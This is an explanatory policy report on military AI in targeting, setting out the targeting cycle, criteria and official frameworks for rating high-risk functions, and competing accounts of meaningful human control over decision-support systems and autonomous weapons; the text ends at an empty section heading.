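# Human control requirements for high-risk military AI: target generation, decision support and weapons

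## How military targeting works and where AI enters it

Targeting is how armed forces decide what and whom to attack, with which weapon, and when. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) dates decision-support systems, programs that process data to help people make decisions, to the 1970s, when they relied on complex decision trees. Newer systems instead learn patterns from large amounts of data. Armed forces use them to propose targets, advise commanders and, in some weapons, find and attack targets after launch.

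The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir makes for the US military. The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) reports that the United States credits such tools with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day in Iran, and RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026) mentions a European general who would like to identify 3,000.

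Governments' discussions of military AI have focused mostly on autonomous weapons, especially in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. But *Deciding under algorithms* (Geairon, 2026) finds that armed forces now concentrate their AI upstream of the use of force, in planning, targeting and judging the effects of attacks. Following a single attack from beginning to end helps show where these uses fit.

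### One attack, step by step

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) divides targeting into six phases, and the US Joint Chiefs of Staff teach almost the same six. In practice the phases overlap and sometimes run at the same time, and staffs return to earlier ones. Suppose an enemy is firing rockets across a border and may be storing more in a warehouse at the edge of a town.

**Setting objectives.** Before anyone considers a specific target such as the warehouse, political leaders approve broad categories of target. The commander of the operation states what attacks are meant to achieve (here, an end to the rocket fire) and how the staff will measure success. AI contributes least at this stage. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, consider its meaningful use here more an aspiration than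 a reality, though AI-assisted wargames may indirectly shape a commander's aims. The Pentagon is trying to go further with Thunderforge, a project to prototype generative AI for joint planning and wargaming (*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, 2025).

**Finding and identifying the target.** Analysts work out how the enemy supplies its launchers and look for the places the supply depends on. They open a file on each candidate, recording what it is, where it is, what it does and why it matters. AI is used heavily at this stage. Software can compare successive satellite images and flag trucks at a building that used to stand empty, or translate intercepted messages. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed its version of Maven from 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition models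 search live satellite and drone feeds and put a yellow box around each possible target on the user's screen.

Software can propose people as targets, as well as buildings, typically by picking out someone whose movements and contacts resemble those of suspected fighters. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* tells an invented story using techniques that its makers say advanced militaries already use. In it, an algorithm scores a 30-year-old man from 1 to 10 on how likely he is to belong to the opposing army. He scores 7, which is the threshold.

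A detected object is only a candidate target until staff have checked it. Intelligence staff test the accuracy of the target file, and operations staff and a legal adviser ask whether the sources are credible, whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives and whether it would be lawful. They also consult the no-strike list, a register of objects that law or policy protects, such as a working hospital. NATO calls this step validation and assigns it to a board chaired by the commander or a delegate. Software can match coordinates against the list or look for contradictions between sources, but it can only check the data it receives.

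The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 shows how much targeting depends on up-to-date data. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) attributes the strike to US forces and puts the dead at 157 or more, 120 of them schoolchildren; the US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, relays US officials' account of the Pentagon's investigation. The military had classified the site as a military facility years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated entries, but Palantir's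 spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence.

**Estimating civilian harm.** If the warehouse passes, trained analysts estimate the civilian deaths and damage an attack might cause, taking account of nearby buildings, the type of weapon, and the method and time of attack. AI might improve the estimate by mapping water, power and other critical infrastructure around the site. NATO, which uses the American method, treats the estimate as an aid to the commander's judgement, not a substitute for it.

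**Choosing a weapon.** Staff choose the weapon alongside the harm estimate, because a larger bomb changes the estimate. In Maven, a user can select a detected target and compare nearby aircraft or other strike assets by time to strike and other factors. Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death* quotes the Pentagon's AI chief saying "left click, right click, left click" while demonstrating how a detection enters this part of the program.

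**Approval.** The commander ranks the nominated targets and signs off a prioritised list, which is a formal order to attack. For each kind of target, someone holds the power to approve a particular attack, which NATO calls target engagement authority. A commander may delegate this authority, depending on the risk and the expected civilian harm, while politically sensitive targets go up to national capitals. AI can rank targets and lay out options. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that humans always make the final decision on whether to engage, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*.

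**The strike.** A subordinate command plans the mission and a crew carries it out. The crew must still call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or if the civilian harm would clearly be excessive. AI can track a moving target or alert an operator when a person arrives at a given place, as Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly does using mobile-phone locations. Some weapons need no operator at this stage. They compare sensor readings with a stored target profile, the set of features that marks something as a target, and attack when the two match.

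**Assessment.** Analysts then judge whether the attack had its intended effect, document harm to civilians, and recommend either another strike or the target's removal from the list. Image-recognition software can estimate damage from pictures taken before and after the attack. The findings inform the next round of targeting, so any mistakes in them carry over.

NATO calls this slower process deliberate targeting. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear unexpectedly or that staff locate too late for the planned list. Staff must complete any remaining identification and checks within the current period of operations, usually 24 hours. They have far less time if the target is, for example, a launcher that will drive away in ten minutes.

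### Three functions, often in one system

Three uses of AI stand out in this process. *Target generation* uses AI to process data and propose people, objects or places as possible targets, mainly in the finding and identifying step. A *decision-support system* gives a commander or staff assessments, predictions or recommended actions without itself releasing force. It can be used at any step, from the first wargame to the damage report. An *autonomous weapon system* operates only at the strike and, once activated, can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator.

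The boundary between target generation and decision support is partly a matter of convention. Blanchard and Bruun count target nomination among the functions of decision-support systems, and technically they are right. The reason to treat target generation separately is that it produces the name of a person or the location of a building to attack, while other decision support gives advice on what to do about a target.

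The boundary is firmer with an autonomous weapon, because a mistake leads to harm differently. If the weapon wrongly marks a civilian vehicle as a tank (a false positive), it attacks the vehicle unless something stops it, whereas somebody has to believe the same error from a decision-support system and act on it before it causes harm.

These functions do not correspond neatly to separate products. Maven finds possible targets and helps users choose how to strike them, in one interface. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) proposes a single design that would run from the first study of the battlefield to evaluation after the mission. Even the firmest distinction, between decision support and autonomous weapons, can depend on a setting. In the American Patriot air-defence system's manual mode, which is close to decision support, the operator decides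 whether to engage the target that the system has detected and selected. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages the target independently, which makes it an autonomous weapon. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that configuration, rules of engagement and command arrangements can determine a system's function more than its intrinsic properties do. An image-recognition model that draws boxes on a screen in a headquarters could, in principle, also steer a drone with a warhead.

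Armed forces and their critics also describe the same system differently. An article in the law journal *JUSTICE* sets out the Israeli position that AI serves only the early intelligence-gathering phase, before corroboration and legal review. Drawing on reports of Israel's use of these tools since October 2023, Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that AI has become part of identifying, selecting and nominating targets. The two accounts overlap, since identification and nomination happen early. The disagreement is over how far an early proposal determines what later reviewers see and approve.

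### The rules on attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs all of these steps, with or without AI. Three of its rules matter most for targeting.

*Distinction* requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the military ones. A warehouse full of rockets is a lawful target, but a school attended by enemy soldiers' children is not. Places with both civilian and military uses, such as an airport or a power grid, are harder to classify. NATO's doctrine is to presume, in case of doubt, that a normally civilian object is not contributing to military action. The United States entered a reservation. In its view, customary law contains no such presumption, and applying one might demand more certainty than combat allows. Two allies could therefore start from different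 defaults when assessing the same uncertain detection.

*Proportionality* applies once the target is lawful. The civilian harm the attacker expects must not be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Suppose a lone enemy lookout is on the roof of an occupied apartment block. The lookout is a lawful target, but the harm from bringing down the building to kill one person would almost certainly be excessive. If a crew on that roof were about to fire rockets at a city, the answer might change. The rule does not specify how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify, so even a good estimate of that harm does not settle whether an attack is lawful.

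*Precautions in attack* are the steps that attackers must take to respect the other two rules. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. For the warehouse, that could mean ordering a fresh satellite image and striking at night, when the workshop next door is empty. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) argues that a force that deliberately shortens the time for checks cannot use the lack of time as an excuse for skipping them.

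The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) stresses in its *Frequently asked questions* that humans, not machines, remain legally responsible for decisions on the use of force. In a submission to the United Nations, the ICRC adds that those who plan, decide upon or carry out an attack must each determine whether it is lawful; they may use tools, but the tool does not comply with the law for them. In NATO's scheme, commanders are responsible for targeting and legal advisers support them, while individuals bear responsibility at every level up to government. Those who carry out an attack may rely on the facts available to them, but they also answer for facts they should reasonably have obtained.

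### In, on and out of the loop

People often describe the human role in targeting by reference to a loop. The US colonel John Boyd pictured combat decisions as a repeating cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and much American doctrine since has treated completing it faster than the enemy as a key to success. AI is attractive because it can speed up this cycle. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) identifies a basic tension between exploiting that speed and keeping human control within the cycle.

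With a human *in the loop*, the system cannot proceed until a person acts. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), a design for the Brazilian armed forces, requires human approval of any recommendation that could affect operations or weapons. With a human *on the loop*, the system proceeds unless a supervisor stops it, as when a crew monitors a Patriot in auto-fire mode. With a human *out of the loop*, nobody approves or stops individual attacks once the system is active. A landmine, which some writers classify as an autonomous weapon, works this way without any AI.

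These labels describe where a person stands in relation to one decision, but not how long the person has, what they can see, or whether anyone would tolerate a refusal. The analyst in the Airwars story is in the loop but has only three minutes to review a man's social-media posts, contacts and movements, partly through machine translations that the analyst cannot check. The analyst skips the remaining evidence and confirms the score. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that judgement can become procedural when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them.

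A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. If one person is to spend an hour reviewing each target, a force needs about 42 reviewers on duty at all times, or 125 at 3,000 targets a day. A force could truthfully claim to have a human in the loop with that many reviewers or with only two.

The label's meaning also depends on which decision it describes. A person in the loop may approve every strike after software has already chosen which few hundred people in a city to put forward for approval. The other two labels cover an equally wide range. A supervisor on the loop may have two minutes or two seconds to stop an engagement. "Out of the loop" describes both a mine that lies in a field for thirty years and a missile that a captain fires at an identified warship on an empty sea, knowing that nobody can recall it.

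## Which military AI functions count as high-risk

Armed forces have limited numbers of reviewers, test teams and senior officers, so they have to decide which uses of AI get the strictest treatment. A high-risk use normally requires extra safeguards, such as more testing, senior approval, trained operators and closer monitoring. The label does not mean that the software is bad or its use unlawful. A target-finding model that makes fewer mistakes than any human analyst is still high-risk because its mistakes can kill people.

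### Seven criteria

The most obvious criterion is the *severity* of the harm an error could cause, judged more by the worst plausible result than by the average one. A convoy-planning program may waste fuel every week without killing anyone, while an image-recognition model that is nearly always right can cause a family to be bombed. Omissions count too, since failing to detect an incoming rocket can lead to as many deaths as a false alarm.

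Harms also differ in *reversibility*, meaning whether anyone can undo them after noticing the mistake. A depot can return surplus tyres. A wrong entry in a target database is also reversible, but only until someone attacks the target. According to US officials, staff had years to correct the entry for the school in Minab.

*Closeness to the use of force* is the number of decisions that people still have to make between the software's output and an attack. A weapon that attacks whatever matches its target profile leaves none, while a proposed target leaves several: validation, the harm estimate, the commander's approval and the crew's final check. Each is a chance to catch an error, but their number can overstate the protection they give, because everyone may be relying on the same file. Staff can also leave out doubts when they pass a target up for approval, so that "possible weapons store,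 moderate confidence" becomes an unqualified entry on a list.

The *time left for a person to intervene* is the time before the harm occurs, minus the time someone needs to notice the problem, decide what to do and get an order through. Suppose a missile will arrive in 40 seconds and an interceptor must launch at least 15 seconds before that. If the operator needs 10 seconds to read the display, 15 seconds remain for thinking. People reviewing a target list for next week can be just as rushed if they have too many proposals to check.

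A function's risk depends partly on *scale*, the number of decisions that a single flaw can affect. If a model proposes a thousand targets a day and 2% are wrong, it produces 20 wrong proposals a day. A human analyst who proposes five targets a day would take four days to produce that many, even if every proposal were wrong. Software errors also tend to repeat. A model that confuses water tanks with fuel tanks may do so in every town it searches, whereas ten analysts will make different mistakes.

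*Opacity* is the difficulty of finding out why the software produced a result. Sometimes nobody can reconstruct the reason, as with many models that learn from data. In other cases an expert could do so, but the person relying on the result cannot, perhaps because the evidence is secret or in a foreign language.

Finally, the risk depends partly on whether the software selects *people or objects*. A tank remains a military object all day, but a fighter who surrenders or falls unconscious is no longer a lawful target, and a score calculated from last month's phone records will not show the change. Software that selects people also tends to rely on contacts and movements, which relatives, medics and journalists may share with fighters. Targeting objects still carries risk because people may be inside them.

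A low score on one of these criteria does not offset a high score on another. Severity and irreversibility separate strike-related software from payroll software, but almost everything that contributes to an attack scores high on both, so time, scale and closeness are more useful for ranking such functions. Opacity is harmless by itself, and an opaque model that sorts spare parts is little cause for concern. A fully transparent rule such as "attack any truck on this road after dark" could still kill dozens of civilians.

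### Sorting by function, technology or consequence

A government could apply the criteria afresh to every system, but it will usually want a quicker way to sort them.

Sorting by *function* means listing the jobs that count as high-risk, such as proposing targets. Officials can apply a list easily, often from the purchasing documents alone. But a broad entry such as "decision support" covers both fuel-planning software and a program that estimates civilian deaths, while a narrow list misses jobs whose danger nobody foresaw. Suppliers can also describe a product in terms that keep it off the list.

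Sorting by *technology* means singling out techniques such as machine learning or generative AI. This helps in deciding how to test a system, since a model that keeps learning may lose a safety feature it had when it was approved. However, it is a poor guide to risk, because it includes the spare-parts model, excludes landmines, and gives an image-recognition model the same rating on a headquarters screen as in an armed drone.

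Sorting by *consequence* means classifying a function by what would happen if its output were wrong. This is closest to what people care about, but it requires a forecast, often made by the office that wants to field the system. Consequences also change when a headquarters finds a new use for an existing tool.

The sensible approach is to combine a list of functions that officials presume to be high-risk, a test based on consequences for any function not on the list, and technology-specific rules for testing.

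### Official classifications

The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) took a similar approach. It treated a use of AI as high-impact if the output served as "a principal basis" for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to safety, human rights or international norms, among other things. Agencies also had to presume a use was high-impact if the AI controlled or significantly influenced certain activities. These included tracking people in real time, solely by biometrics, for military action, and classifying someone as a terrorist or other security threat where this could affect the person's safety.

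High-impact uses required a risk assessment, realistic testing and operator training. Agencies also had to counter automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They could use the AI only if its benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks. These duties applied to the AI function rather than the whole information system, which suits a product like Maven that combines many functions.

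A separate list of prohibited uses included removing the human "in the loop" from actions critical to presidential decisions on nuclear weapons. The entry most relevant to targeting was listed as a ban but set a strict condition. Agencies could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before an attack, including whether civilians were present, without rigorous testing and oversight by the trained personnel responsible for the estimates.

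The lists left gaps. A model that scored people as suspected fighters would probably have fallen under the presumption, but a model that proposed buildings as targets was not listed, so an agency would have had to decide whether it met the general definition. The framework left autonomous weapons to a separate Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09.

The framework is no longer in force. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds National Security Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". The new memorandum does not name the framework, but the Biden administration issued the framework to carry out section 4.2 of Memorandum 25, so the phrase almost certainly includes it.

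Trump's memorandum gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to write a new governance policy for AI in national security systems. No replacement list of prohibited and high-impact uses appears to be public. The memorandum requires all national security AI to be tested, reliable and controllable, but it does not single out riskier uses. The administration says earlier policies created "undue bureaucracy" that slowed adoption. The privacy group EPIC objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The title is accurate about risk categories, at least until a replacement list appears.

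The United States led the non-binding *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), which 32 states had endorsed by 1 November 2023. It calls for senior officials to oversee the development and deployment of military AI with "high-consequence applications". The declaration does not define this term, but says that it includes weapons and is not limited to them.

Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, come closer to a criterion. Steene, a Pentagon official, helped develop the Declaration. They read it as covering everything from payroll to weapons, and as calling for stricter testing and safeguards as the consequences of failure grow, but this sets no threshold for "high" risk. They also note that the clause on senior oversight does not cover use. An officer could therefore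 use an approved tool for a riskier purpose without another senior review, although the Declaration separately asks states to give each system explicit, well-defined uses.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) moved towards a list of high-risk functions and then away from one. At the first summit, in The Hague, the REAIM (2023) Call to Action acknowledged that many of the risks were still unforeseeable. The REAIM (2024) Blueprint for Action, from Seoul, named possible "high impact applications": AI-enabled weapons, decision-support systems for combat operations, and AI in cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. The Blueprint sorts applications by function but leaves unclear whether, for instance, intelligence software that proposes targets counts as decision support "for combat operations".

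REAIM's *Pathways to Action*, from the 2026 summit in A Coruña, contains no such list. It gives factors for deciding how much human involvement is appropriate, including the operational context, the function, the technology, operators' training and fatigue, and the risks and benefits. Testing requirements should be proportionate to benefits and risks. This approach is more flexible than the Seoul list, but two states could apply the same factors to the same system and reach opposite conclusions.

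The A Coruña declaration also has less support than the Seoul text. According to the Carnegie Council (2024), 61 countries endorsed the Seoul text, reportedly including the United States but not China. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reported that only 35 of the 85 countries attending in A Coruña signed, and that neither the United States nor China did. The list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45 countries.

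Binding laws on AI offer little help in identifying high-risk military functions, because they leave military systems out. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, places requirements on high-risk systems but does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. *Recital 24*, in the Act's preamble, justifies this exclusion on the ground that public international law is the more appropriate framework. The Act also does not cover an army's use of a civilian product, whether or not the product has been modified.

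South Korea's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), in force since 22 January 2026, defines "high-impact AI" by its potential effect on life, safety or fundamental rights in listed areas such as energy, health care and transport. The list includes police software that analyses faces for arrests, but army software that identifies fighters by their faces may be exempt because the law excludes defence and security AI designated by presidential decree.

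English summaries differ on how far this exclusion reaches. Chambers' *A New Era for AI* describes AI "developed and used exclusively" for such purposes, while NYCU, a Taiwanese university, has "developed or used solely". If an army buys a commercial translation program, only the wording with "or" would clearly exclude it. MLex reports that backers of a proposed separate Korean law on defence AI argue that there is currently no legal basis for regulating it systematically.

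Both exclusions leave the question of whether military AI is high-risk to other bodies of law and policy, and neither implies that it is low-risk. IHL does not classify software by risk.

### Two objections

Critics of a broad definition can argue that nearly everything an army does contributes to an attack somewhere, even a program that schedules kitchen deliveries, because pilots need food. Suppose a headquarters uses 200 AI tools and its one test team needs two weeks to evaluate each properly. The team would need nearly eight years to evaluate them all, but only 40 weeks to evaluate the 20 most dangerous. If every tool counts as high-risk, the team will have to rush, and it may give the program that estimates civilian deaths no more attention than the kitchen scheduler.

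The opposite view is that only functions that fire weapons are high-risk, because a recommendation harms nobody until a person acts on it, and that person is legally responsible. The Israeli description of AI as an early intelligence aid relies on similar reasoning. This view is right to put autonomous weapons in the highest category, since their errors can cause harm without a person first accepting them.

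But legal responsibility does not enable a commander to detect a mistake. Someone who approves an attack on a warehouse has not personally watched the trucks, listened to the phone calls or counted the people next door. The decision depends on information from other people and from programs, and if any of it is wrong, even a careful commander may wrongly approve the attack.

A function is high-risk if a wrong output, believed by everyone who receives it, could lead to force hitting someone or something that should have been spared, even though those people otherwise do their work properly. A kitchen scheduler is not high-risk, because an error might disrupt pilots' meals but would not misdirect a strike. A program that converts coordinates between map systems is high-risk, even if it contains no AI, because one swapped digit would change where a bomb lands.

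The rating assumes that everyone believes the output, which is deliberately pessimistic. Otherwise, a force could cite its reviewers to justify a low rating, then cite the low rating to justify doing without reviewers. Once a function is over the threshold, the seven criteria help determine how strict the controls should be.

### Five hard cases

A *logistics forecaster* predicts how much fuel and ammunition a force will need. If it underestimates the demand for small precision bombs, a unit may have only large ones left. That could endanger civilians, but staff doing their work properly would estimate the harm from the available bomb and might call off the attack. The forecaster therefore stays below the threshold. Its rating changes if analysts use the same model to predict which buildings hold enemy supplies, because it is then generating targets. A forecaster for medical supplies deserves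 serious testing because its errors could kill patients even without any misuse of force.

A *protected-site checker* compares proposed targets with the no-strike list. It may well save lives, but it can also lead staff to check less carefully. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are protected, the software misses 5% of those, and staff checking by themselves miss 10%. The software alone misses one site and the staff alone miss two. If both check and their errors are independent, they miss 0.1 sites on average, or one in every ten such batches. If the staff stop looking because the software has found nothing, the average rises to one site per batch.

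The checker also shows a weakness in the American phrase "a principal basis". A mistaken "clear" result can remove the only reason not to attack a building, even though nobody attacks a building principally because it is absent from a no-strike list. Showing only warnings, and never a "clear" result, would help only a little, since staff may soon treat the absence of a warning as clearance.

The dangerous error in a *civilian-harm estimator* is an underestimate. If the program predicts three deaths where thirty are likely, a commander may approve an attack that would be plainly excessive given the correct figure. The commander cannot tell from the number that the program has missed a family in the basement. The American framework was right to treat this function more strictly than most, even though the software never proposes a target or controls a weapon.

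A *missile-warning classifier* decides whether a sensor has detected a launch or something harmless, such as a fire. Real launches are rare, so even an accurate classifier may raise mostly false alarms. Suppose sensors record 10,000 events a year, of which five are launches. A classifier that catches all five and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will produce about ten false alarms, so two in three alarms will be false. Commanders may have only minutes to decide whether an alarm is real, and a mistaken response could start a war. A false alarm is much less dangerous if it only sends people to shelters, though a missed launch could still kill them.

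The risk of a *translation tool* depends on its use, so a force would have to rate it by that use and record when the use changes. Suppose a plumber says on the phone that the tubes will arrive on Thursday, and the software writes "launch tubes". The error would be embarrassing in a summary of local news, but in the target file for the warehouse it could become the evidence that the building stores rockets. An analyst who does not know the language, like the one in the Airwars story who relied on machine translations, has no way to notice the error. Having a linguist listen to the original is a good control for the high-risk use, but that use should still be rated high-risk.

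| Function | Rating | Main reason | What would change the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics forecaster | Not high-risk | An error disrupts supply, but does not make a protected person or place look like a target | Using it to locate enemy supplies makes it high-risk |
| Protected-site checker | High-risk | A missed site can remove the last objection to an unlawful attack | Using it only to audit past attacks, with no effect on future ones |
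| Civilian-harm estimator | High-risk | A low estimate can make an excessive attack look acceptable | Using it only in training exercises |
| Missile-warning classifier | High-risk, with the strictest controls | A false alarm can prompt an attack within minutes, and a missed launch can cost many lives | Limiting it to shelter alarms reduces the danger of false alarms, but not of missed launches |
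| Translation tool feeding a target file | High-risk in this use | A mistranslation can become evidence that the user cannot check | Using it only for material that plays no part in targeting |

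## What human control means

Someone has control over an attack if they have the knowledge, time, authority and technical means to determine whether, where and against what force is used. Losing any one of these means losing control. A commander who learns that a suspected ammunition convoy is carrying refugees lacks the technical means to stop a drone attack if the radio link to the drone has failed. A corporal with the same information and a working link lacks the authority to stop it if under orders never to interrupt an engagement.

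One way to check for human control is to imagine that the facts had been different. A person in control of an attack on trucks, for example, would have found out in time if the trucks had held refugees, and the attack would then have stopped.

People often mistake approval, supervision, responsibility or technical reliability for control, but each can exist without it.

*Approval* means only that a person says yes. The *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), by the British campaign group Article 36, gives the example of someone who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information. The weapon cannot fire without this person, but the person makes no decision about whether it should.

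*Supervision*, the role of a human on the loop, gives control only if the supervisor has time to understand the problem and act. A human can also have control without supervising. For example, a captain who fires an unrecallable missile at a warship on an empty sea is out of the loop after launch, but has already made all the important decisions.

*Responsibility* means answering for what happens. A defence ministry can make an officer answerable for every strike by a weapon without giving that officer any influence over the strikes. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) points out that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Blaming someone who lacked them may be unfair, and courts may refuse to do it.

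*Technical reliability* means that a system consistently does what its designers built it to do. Reliability supports control, since nobody can foresee the effects of a weapon that behaves differently each time. But a reliable weapon may still consistently hit things its user would have spared. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) describes an imaginary arrow that steers itself back onto the path its archer programmed, and concludes that the arrow follows human intent without being under human control. That seems too strict if the archer chose the target and the arrow only corrects for wind. The conclusion is more convincing for an arrow that picks its own target and happens to hit what the archer wanted.

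### Three accounts

Article 36 also coined the phrase "meaningful human control", according to *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. Article 36 (2016) bases the idea on the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and that pressing a button "without cognitive clarity or awareness" does not count as control. Human control must therefore reach some threshold, and "meaningful" refers to that threshold without specifying its level.

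The group proposed four elements to help states set that level. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent enough for its users to understand. Users need accurate information about the outcome they want, the weapon and its target profile, and the place and any civilians nearby. A person must judge and act while this information is still current, and may need a way to stop a weapon that operates for a long time. Finally, the commander and those who build the weapon and supply the information must be accountable.

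Article 36 also argues that, in equally complex environments, a user has less control over a weapon that searches a larger area for longer. Suppose civilian trucks that the software would mistake for military ones appear at a rate of one an hour per 1,000 square kilometres. A weapon that searches 2 square kilometres for 20 minutes has about one chance in 1,500 of meeting such a truck. If the same weapon searches 200 square kilometres for a day, it will meet about five, so the user knows much less about what it will attack, even though the software is the same.

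The elements do not specify how much of each is enough. Article 36 acknowledges this, using the example of a group of fighting vehicles. A commander who knows the area well can reasonably judge an attack on all of them together. As the vehicles spread out over less familiar terrain, the commander's judgement becomes less informed, and at some point it is no longer reasonable. Existing law does not define that point either.

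The user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, where or when, according to a 2020 report by SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The report groups the measures that can compensate for this into three kinds. Limits on the weapon restrict its targets, its effects, and the area and duration of its operation, and may include a mechanism that shuts it down. Limits on the environment confine the weapon to areas without civilians or keep civilians out of the area where it is used. Measures for human-machine interaction let someone watch the weapon and intervene.

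More of one control measure can make up for less of another. A weapon that attacks only incoming missiles over closed waters may need little supervision, but one used near a busy road would need strict limits and someone watching it throughout. The legal benchmark for these measures is that the user must be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects and able to limit them as international humanitarian law requires.

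The ICRC (2022) has recommended making all three kinds of limits international rules. Much existing practice resembles these limits. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), armed forces use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally away from civilians and often under supervision. The ICRC warns that these constraints are loosening.

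The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask how people must be connected to a machine to be morally responsible for what it does. They adapt a theory by John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which a person is responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. From this theory they derive two conditions, *tracking* and *tracing*.

*Tracking* requires the whole system, including its operators, to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. If children were at the target, the system would have to detect them and, if their presence gave the commander a reason to hold fire, hold fire. Getting the right result is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure of tracking with software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. Its results were excellent, but it relied on snow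 in the background, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

*Tracing* requires at least one person, somewhere between design and use, who understands what the system can do and realises that others may rightly hold them accountable for it. For example, a weapon's programmers may know that it confuses tractors with rocket launchers but assume that the army is responsible for its use. The commander may accept responsibility but, because of poor training, believe the weapon can tell the two apart. In this case nobody meets both parts of the condition, even though everyone acts in good faith.

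An attack can satisfy both conditions and still be wrong. The two philosophers accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for military advantage is in control of an unlawful attack. Their account also allows the relevant reasons to be those of a designer or a legislator, so a weapon could be under human control but not under the control of the officer who launches it. The conditions are still rather abstract for engineers. *Meaningful human control* (2021) notes that nobody had yet specified the general system properties that would help put them into practice.

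### Three hard cases

A naval close-in defence gun shoots down missiles in the last seconds before they reach a ship, too quickly for anyone to approve each burst. On the open sea, the crew can still have good control by all three accounts. They know what the gun attacks, decide when to switch it on, warn other ships and aircraft to stay away, and can switch it off. If the ship enters a strait beneath a busy air route, the crew have less control over the gun because they can no longer assume that anything approaching fast is a missile.

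Tracking also requires the gun to distinguish targets for the right reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that Goalkeeper, a gun of this kind, classified an Argentine missile as friendly during the Falklands war because it was French-made. This account is doubtful, since the Royal Navy bought Goalkeeper only after that war, but the example works as a hypothetical. The captain wants to shoot down hostile missiles, and a gun that classifies missiles by manufacturer does not track that reason.

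An *anti-vehicle mine* explodes when something, typically a heavy vehicle, sets off its trigger. It is simple, reliable and easy to understand, but a bus may set it off years after soldiers lay it. By Article 36's elements, control fails because nobody has current information or can intervene. Fences and warning signs would fit the SIPRI and ICRC measures, but they did not adequately protect civilians from anti-personnel mines, which a 1997 treaty bans. Soldiers would have far more control over a mine that disarms itself after 12 hours, on a road they have closed and are watching.

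Whether the mine meets the tracking condition depends on what the commander intends. If the commander wants to stop only tanks, the mine fails because it cannot distinguish a tank from a bus. But if the commander wants to stop all traffic, civilian or not, the mine does exactly what the commander intends and seems to pass. An account of control therefore cannot replace the rules on whom and what an army may attack.

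An officer who approves every target without reading the files has the authority and means to refuse, and perhaps the time, but lacks the necessary knowledge. The officer would approve even a file that described a school. Article 36's elements make this failure obvious. The SIPRI and ICRC measures are less helpful here, partly because they concern weapons and partly because the officer can, on paper, intervene in every attack.

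Tracing depends on what other people did. If a target board understood the software and checked each file carefully, the board may have human control, but the officer's signature adds nothing to it. If the board relied on the officer to catch mistakes while the officer relied on the board, nobody has control. The officer may still be legally responsible.

### Judgement or control?

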